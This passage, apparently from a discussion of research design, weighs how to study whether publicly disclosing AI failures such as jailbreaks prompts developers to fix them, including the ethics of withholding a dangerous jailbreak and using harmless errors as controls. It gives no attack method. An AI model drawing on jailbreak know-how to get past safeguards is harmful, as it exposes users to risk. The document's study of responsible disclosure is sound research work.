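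It would also be unethical to keep a dangerous jailbreak from a developer for a year, because that would leave people at risk. The team could report all 200 privately and publish only half, but that would measure what publicity adds to a private report, not the full effect of disclosure. The team could safely withhold harmless failures, such as miscounting letters or getting car-wash puzzles wrong. But those are the failures that general progress is most likely to remove, so the result might not apply to jailbreaks.
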